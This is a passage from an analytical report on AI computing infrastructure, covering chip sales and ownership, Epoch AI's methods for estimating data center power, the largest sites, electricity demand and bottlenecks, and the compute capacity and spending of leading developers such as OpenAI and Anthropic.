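| 2024 | 3.84 million | 3.32 million | 0.87 |
| January to September 2025 | 3.28 million | 5.97 million | 1.82 |

From 2022 to 2024, the number of chips Nvidia sold grew fivefold and their total computing capacity grew twelvefold. Average capacity per chip would have risen further in 2024 without the H20, which made up a quarter of the chips sold that year but only 4% of the capacity. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold 3% fewer chips than a year earlier, but their combined capacity was almost three times as large.

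Part of this contrast depends on what counts as a chip. A Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, while an H100 has one. Huang counts the dies separately, which is why Nvidia's slide showed 6 million Blackwells instead of 3 million. Counted in dies, Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% higher than a year earlier. This count is more relevant for the factories that make the dies.

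### Who makes the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks down the capacity sold in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100e sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 66% |
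| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their capacity doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips are also more powerful. This one quarter is weak evidence of the longer trend, since second-quarter shipments, at about 1 million H100e, were hardly larger than Google's total at the end of 2025.

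Broadcom forecasts $21.7 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for a single quarter, more than the $20 billion it earned from these products in all of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Besides Google's TPUs, the forecast covers networking and chips for other customers, including OpenAI and Meta. Some of the new TPUs go to Anthropic, so Broadcom's shipments are no longer a measure of how many chips Google owns.

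### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100 equivalents or a quarter of the total, mainly because of its TPUs. According to an article on longform.social, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

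The estimates for each company are less certain than the sales totals. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among them, and adjusts a company's share where its capital spending suggests a different figure.

The company that owns a chip is also not always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity from cloud companies, so a chip counted in Microsoft's total may be running OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* places a significant minority of the world's capacity in an "Other" category, which excludes hyperscalers, large cloud companies, frontier developers and Chinese customers.

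About 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records. China's share includes chips made there. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but its interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, not the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

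Legal imports from Nvidia had almost stopped by the third quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's table, the H20s sold that quarter had a combined capacity of less than 3,000 H100e, compared with about 130,000 for Huawei's chips. Huawei's chips made up about 6% of the chips sold worldwide in 2025 but only about 4% of the computing capacity.

### Installation and wear

The delay between delivery and use varies. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, though by the end of the year installation took only weeks. Nvidia can also record a sale when a chip reaches a server manufacturer, before any data center receives it. If the whole delay from recorded sale to use is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point, compared with 12 million if it is two quarters. A one-quarter delay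 would also reduce the rough estimate of 42 million for September 2026 to about 33 million in operation.

Epoch AI considers a life of three to six years likely, but there is little public evidence on how fast AI chips wear out. Its totals still include retired chips, and how much these matter depends on how fast sales grow. If total sales grow by a factor of *g* each year and chips last *L* years, the retired share of all chips ever sold is

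*g*<sup>−*L*</sup>

With growth of 2.5 times a year and a chip lifespan of four years, this share is under 3%. If growth had long been only 1.3 times a year, it would be 35%. A lasting slowdown would therefore make the total depend much more on how long chips last.

Chips usually stop being used for the most advanced training before they wear out. For leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 across designs. A company that buys a chip two years after its release can expect about two years of frontier training from it, although the chip can still run finished models after that. The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and reached the median age in the second half of 2026. By then, the H100s and H200s sold outside China made up only about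 a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

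## Data center size and electricity use

Companies put many of these chips into very large data centers. By September 2026 Epoch AI had identified 86 AI data centers, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's database focuses on sites of about 100 MW or more, mostly in the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find, but together they could hold many chips.

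### How Epoch AI measures a site

Owners rarely publish a data center's power capacity or the number of chips it holds, so Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports and permits, then looks for the site in satellite images. In Mississippi, for example, its researchers had read only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation.

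Because backup generators pollute, owners normally need an air quality permit for them, and the permit documents list their number and power. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so adding up the generators' power gives an estimate of the site's peak demand. This works less well for the largest AI data centers, many of which have much less backup power than they would need to run the whole site.

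Cooling equipment provides another estimate, since nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its size and on the number and width of its fans. The researchers count the units in a satellite image and calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

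The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which are not part of IT power. At one building in Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to a cooling capacity of 211.7 MW.

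When Epoch AI knows which chips a site contains, it can calculate the power more reliably:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, drawn from sources that included direct reports of the power capacity and its own models of the cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

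Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that range is roughly 710 to 1,400 MW. When Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence, such as chip counts, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But it had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

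The biggest mistakes can come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model for cooling towers gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not cover them.

### The largest sites

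Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest sites in November 2026 and the five largest planned sites. A dash means that the figure is in neither ranking.

| Site | Owner | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
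| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | – | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle (for OpenAI) | – | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | – | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Including cooling and electrical losses, New Carlisle needs about 1.24 GW, roughly 60 times as much as the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

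New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is only 10%, much less than the margin of error, so the order could easily be wrong. The order also depends on the measure, since Colossus 2 would need about 1.32 GW of facility power, more than New Carlisle, under Epoch AI's usual overhead factors (1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceX).

Colossus 2 is also ahead in computing capacity. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, compared with 820,000 for New Carlisle. This is probably because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium chips, which perform fewer 8-bit operations per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

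### Build times

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. Smaller ones can go up much faster. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

Large sites open in stages, so a company can use the first buildings for many months before it finishes the last. Colossus 2, for example, had no chips running in early September 2025, but had 280,000 H100 equivalents by mid-October and 560,000 by April 2026.

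Epoch AI measures build times from when land clearing or construction becomes visible to two later points, the first sign that the site is operating and the date when facility power reaches 1 GW. If satellite images show a finished roof but no clearer evidence of operation, Epoch AI assumes that the building starts operating 150 days later, or once cooling and power equipment is in place if that takes longer.

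The method also leaves out the time before construction, when the developer buys land and applies for permits and a grid connection. It excludes sites that stall before reaching 1 GW, so their delays aren't counted. Construction of the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin, now the largest planned site, paused in January 2025.

### Records for computing capacity and power

In September 2024 the largest site was the first Colossus, with 100,000 H100e. New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta later held the record, and by the end of May 2026 it stood at 760,000 H100e, at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Epoch AI calculates that the record in H100e has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

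In yearly terms, these doubling times mean growth of

computing capacity: 2<sup>12/7</sup> = 3.3 times a year

power: 2<sup>12/10</sup> = 2.3 times a year

computation per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.4 times a year

If the true doubling times were half a month longer or shorter than the rounded figures, the gain in computation per watt could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. The calculated gain agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but this is partly a result of Epoch AI's method. It doesn't know the exact hardware at most sites, so it estimates the power first, then calculates the computing capacity from the specifications of the chips that the owner was probably installing at the time.

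The study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues covers a longer period, from 2019 to early 2025. It includes about 500 systems, and its trends are based on the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

| Growth per year | Ten fastest systems, 2019–2025 | Largest site, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.5 times (90% interval: 2.4–2.7) | 3.3 times |
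| Power | 2.0 times (1.6–2.2) | 2.3 times |
| Computation per watt | 1.34 times (1.25–1.43) | 1.4 times |

By these figures, computing capacity now grows faster mainly because companies add power faster, and efficiency improves at about the same rate as before. The study fitted each trend separately, so its figures for power and efficiency don't multiply to exactly 2.5.

The table may understate the change in growth because it compares the trend across ten systems with the growth of only the largest system at each time. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer that needed 13 MW. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which was over 50 times as fast and needed 300 MW. Between those dates, the leading system's speed grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year and its power use by a factor of about 1.7. Growth since 2024 looks much faster than that. But Summit was unusually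 large for its time, which lowers the earlier rates, and the recent rates are based on only two years of data.

Growth in the study came about equally from more chips and better chips, each of which multiplied performance by 1.6 a year. Companies accounted for most of the growth. Their leading systems became 2.7 times faster each year, compared with 1.9 times for those of governments and universities. Companies' share of the computing capacity in the data rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The true shift may have been larger, since companies disclose less about their systems than governments do. The study covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

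Pilz and colleagues calculated that if these trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 GW of power. The largest sites now under construction are close to that path. If power doubled every year from Colossus's 300 MW, it would reach about 2.9 GW in mid-2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 2.7 GW of facility power.

If the IT power record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by then, well above Fairwater's planned 2.3 GW. The sites Epoch AI knows of therefore imply slower growth after 2026. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once it is under construction, so a company could still build a larger one in time, but it would have to start very soon.

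### Electricity use worldwide

The figures so far are for AI data centers, but companies also run data centers for email, video, banking and other online services. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, estimates that all of them together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. This was 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Dividing by the hours in a year gives the average draw:

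485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 0.055 TW = 55 GW

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) splits the IEA's figures between AI-focused data centers and the rest:

| | Use in 2025 | Average draw | IEA projection for 2030 | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | 155 TWh | 17.7 GW | 465 TWh | 53 GW |
| Other data centers | 330 TWh | 37.7 GW | 480 TWh | 55 GW |
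| Total | 485 TWh | 55.4 GW | 945 TWh | 108 GW |

In November 2026 the IEA published a slightly higher projection. Data centers will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 114 GW, if governments follow their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that AI is the main reason for the increase.

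Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but their share is much higher in some places. They used about 5% of the electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but people are using AI more and giving it harder tasks. Google reported that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. The IEA estimates that a request to an AI agent that reasons through a problem uses around 50 watt-hours, about 200 times as much. Future electricity use depends heavily on how many people use agents and for what, so any forecast for 2030 is very uncertain.

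### Why estimates of electricity use differ

Even estimates for past years differ widely. The data company S&P Global estimated that data centers used 788 TWh of electricity in 2025, over 60% more than the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data explains that S&P, unlike the IEA, includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh. That leaves a gap of roughly 100 to 150 TWh.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the organizations' different methods. S&P starts with the capacity of the world's data centers and assumes what share of it they use. Assuming an average load of 70% instead of 55% raises the result by 27%, which would be enough to explain the remaining gap. The IEA tries to estimate the electricity use of computers and cooling more directly. Neither organization explains its method in detail, so outsiders can't tell which figure is better.

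Estimates based on AI chips have the same problem. Epoch AI calculates that the world's AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. Running at full load for a year, those data centers would use 263 TWh, far more than the IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centers.

However, capacity was much lower at the start of 2025, not all chips were running, and those that were did not run at full load all the time. A rough calculation can assume that capacity doubled during the year, that chips took three months to install and that the average load was 70%:

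| Step | Average power | Energy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GW at full load all year | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Capacity doubles during the year | 21.6 GW | 190 TWh |
| Chips start running three months after sale | 18.2 GW | 159 TWh |
| Average load of 70% | 12.7 GW | 112 TWh |

The result is now lower than the IEA's figure, but modest changes to the assumptions would make the two agree. The two figures also don't cover exactly the same thing, because some AI chips are in ordinary data centers and AI-focused data centers also run other equipment.

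The growth rates are harder to reconcile. The IEA estimates that electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, while the power capacity of AI chips roughly doubled. Using satellite tracking, the IEA also found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which is also about a doubling each year. Electricity use may have grown more slowly because owners fill new buildings with servers gradually, or because the IEA's AI-focused category includes many older sites that grow more slowly.

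If electricity use triples between 2025 and 2030, as the IEA forecasts, it will grow about 25% a year. Computation per watt improves 1.4 times a year, so the computing capacity in use could grow only about 1.7 times a year, compared with 3.3 times a year since 2022. But the same calculation gives growth of 2.1 times for 2025, while the number of H100e sold to date tripled that year. The IEA's figures may therefore understate how fast AI computing is growing, and some critics consider its forecasts too conservative.

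### What slows construction

A data center that takes two years to build may have to wait longer for electricity. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), lists the main bottlenecks on a timeline that extends to six years. They include gas turbines, transformers (which change the voltage of electricity), grid connections and new transmission lines, as well as memory and advanced packaging for the chips.

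Before connecting a large site, a grid operator must check whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and may have to build new ones. Projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 GW are waiting in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include data centers, wind and solar farms, and batteries. The IEA estimates that new grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term, so a lack of power lines is only part of the reason for the delays.

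Flexible rules might let a data center connect to the grid sooner if it agrees to use less power when demand is highest. Grids have spare capacity outside the busiest hours of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours at full load. Few data centers have done this so far, partly because training needs steady power.

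Sudden changes in AI data centers' power demand can also strain the grid. When thousands of chips work on the same task, a site's servers can repeatedly raise or lower their demand by more than half their rated capacity within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and data center developers compete for transformers with everyone else who needs to expand the grid. Some key parts come from only a few producers, notably in China.

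These limits matter more in smaller countries. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the 30 GW of AI data center capacity worldwide at the end of 2025 would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Within the United States, companies plan gigawatt sites in states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles.

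Local opposition can also delay or block projects. Kauf found that 19 of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many residents worry about electricity prices, but the evidence that data centers raise them is mixed. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study cited by Ostrovsky found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower prices. Higher sales can spread the cost of the grid over more customers. From 2020 to 2025, prices in states with many data centers, such as Virginia, often rose less than the national average.

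In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centers. Some industry observers instead blame the regional grid operator's forecasts of future demand. If they are right, expected data centers can raise prices before they are built.

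The evidence of local air pollution is clearer. Nitrogen dioxide rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's first Colossus data center after the company installed gas turbines there, reportedly without pollution controls. Nitrogen dioxide can aggravate respiratory diseases.

Ostrovsky still expects US electricity supply to keep up with demand, because electricity costs little compared with chips and AI companies can afford to pay more for it. This is a good argument about price, but paying more can't always shorten the wait for a turbine or a transmission line. The IEA gives these delays more weight, so it considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely.

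### Announced projects and on-site gas

Companies have announced far more data centers than they are likely to build. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA expects the average power use of all the world's data centers to rise by only 53 to 59 GW between 2025 and 2030. Capacity is normally higher than average use, but Britain would still account for a very large share of the world's growth if developers built all 140.

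In the first half of 2026, proposals for data centers above 100 MW continued at 2025's record pace, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% to 64%, while the combined share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%.

Sites under construction are a better guide. The five largest on Epoch AI's list would have 9.1 GW of IT power when complete. Two of them are already among the three largest sites today, and together they had 2.0 GW of this in November 2026. The sites' final sizes and completion dates could still change.

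To avoid waiting for a grid connection, some companies build their own power plants next to their data centers, usually with gas turbines. In the United States, companies plan 47 GW of these on-site gas projects, according to Kauf. Using satellite images, the IEA found that land clearing or construction had started at only about a fifth of the projects.

On-site plants that are separate from the grid need a lot of spare capacity because they can't draw on other power stations when a generator fails or demand jumps. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas turbines. If the 47 GW refers to turbine capacity, the planned projects could supply only 28 to 36 GW of demand. The spare turbines also add to the turbine shortage, so on-site gas may not be faster than a grid connection if many companies choose it at once.

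Data center operators have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from small modular nuclear reactors, a new type of plant that manufacturers hope to produce in factories. The capacity covered by these agreements grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agreements depend on developers completing the reactors, so they don't solve today's delays.

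Most operators still prefer the grid, and sites that start with their own turbines almost always connect to it eventually. The IEA expects on-site gas capacity for data centers to reach 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. Excluding spare capacity, these plants would supply roughly 9 to 21 GW. The grid would have to provide most of the remaining increase in demand.

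## How much computing power the leading developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so ownership figures don't show how much computing capacity they use. Google and Meta own huge fleets, but Google rents some of its chips to cloud customers, and both companies use some of their chips to run the AI that chooses which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates the capacity that five developers have available for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips.

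### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 GW for the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, and estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. These figures measure electrical power, so Epoch AI had to work out how many chips that power could run.

To convert OpenAI's power capacity into H100 equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI meant IT power, a reading it gives a 90% probability (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). If OpenAI meant facility power, its capacity at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. Epoch AI also assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier, because OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and rents them on long contracts.

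The last step is to convert power into H100e for each type of chip. An H100 needs 1,275 watts including its share of the server, or 1,453 watts after adding the usual 14% for other computing equipment. One megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100s. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of these chips provides about 1,210 H100e.

| End of year | OpenAI's reported power | Epoch AI's estimate | H100e per megawatt |
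|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and computing capacity per megawatt grew 1.8-fold. Total computing capacity therefore grew about 17-fold, or roughly fourfold each year.

Rounding makes the size of this increase less precise than it looks. A reported 0.2 GW could be from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, which alone would put the increase between 13 and 23 times.

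Epoch AI checked the results against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the estimated rate of spending at the end of each year by typical rental prices gives 506,000 H100e for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the estimate based on power, but the 2024 figure is about 30% higher. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 3.2 times in 2025 by the spending method, compared with 4.5 times by the power method. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a specific date, while the spending figures are totals for a whole year.

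### Five developers compared

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's division for frontier AI.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5 times |
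| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0 times |
| Total | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | | 4.2 times |

The total is about 38% of the 16 million H100e that were probably running worldwide at the time.

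The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most reliable, because nearly all its chips were in the two Colossus data centers, whose size SpaceX has largely disclosed. The figure for Anthropic starts from a less neutral source, a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that its competitor had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips used about half of this power, which lowers the average for Anthropic's fleet to 865 H100e per megawatt.

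Other evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses had another 200,000. Anthropic rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs as well, so a total above 1 million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo implies that it had about 75% as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's chips.

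For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69% were running, or 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business. Some of that half also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

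This gives about 1.6 million H100e, though Epoch AI admits that the two percentages involve "significant guesswork". SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone used about 40% of Google's capacity. If that is right, adding the chips that run Gemini could easily bring DeepMind's share above half.

The estimate for Meta has a similar problem. Its recommendation systems are also large AI models, and analysts think they use about half of its chips. Epoch AI had even less evidence about the 2024 split for both companies, so their growth rates in the table are much less certain than OpenAI's.

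The chips that run a developer's models through other companies' cloud services are also hard to classify. Epoch AI counts these chips for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for them, and they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's capacity in 2025. OpenAI doesn't pay for the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

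Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but capacity has clearly kept growing. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by then. That would be about three times OpenAI's capacity a year earlier and four times Anthropic's.

Some of Anthropic's growth came from renting chips that another developer already had, which did not add to the world's stock. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first Colossus data center, with about 280,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and part of Colossus 2. By the middle of the year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites, and perhaps 1.1 million of those remained available to SpaceXAI.

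### What developers spend on computing

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year, so it has nearly caught up with OpenAI.

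Anthropic's filings for its share sale allow this spending to be compared with its revenue. The company recorded $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Forlini (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026) reported $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

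| Period | Anthropic's computing costs | Revenue | Costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 151% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 71% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | $17.0 billion | almost 60% |

The share rose again in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic needed more capacity at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of its costs were for short-term contracts, which are much more expensive than its long-term ones. Much of this may come from the SpaceX deal, which costs $1.25 billion a month and lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Anthropic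 classes this contract as short-term, it would make up $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion.

A contract between SpaceX and Google shows how expensive such capacity has become. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI thinks are Blackwell chips with a total of about 280,000 H100e. A month has about 730 hours, so the price is

$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) = $4.50 per H100e per hour

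In August 2025 SemiAnalysis found rental prices of only $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for long contracts. Anthropic's $5.0 billion a quarter would rent about 1.5 million H100e at $1.50 an hour, but only about 500,000 at $4.50. Anthropic's capacity has therefore probably grown more slowly in 2026 than its spending.

### Anthropic's commitments to 2045

Reports of Anthropic's October prospectus differ on how much the company has promised to spend on computing. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion, with $417 billion for capacity that becomes available in 2026 or 2027 and the rest for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

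Rijo points out that the October filing left the total blank, so readers had to add up separate items. Forlini also listed up to $120.5 billion for chips from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to lease data centers that partners will set up and manage. If her total leaves out both, the full sum is about $790 billion to $810 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure.

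On November 2, Anthropic added the missing total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

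The $70.7 billion is a better guide to near-term growth than the headline total. It is about 1.8 times Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on computing, and slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's level. Anthropic can meet this commitment only if its revenue keeps growing or it uses money from investors. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

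Some of the commitments require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, but $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

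### Research and customers

Developers split their computing capacity between R&D compute, which they use for experiments and training, and inference compute, which runs finished models, mostly for customers. If all of a developer's new chips served customers, its researchers could run no more experiments than before. Growth in total capacity is therefore a poor measure of growth in R&D compute.

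Few developers publish how they split their computing power. Epoch AI compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from disclosures they made when they sold shares in January 2026. OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
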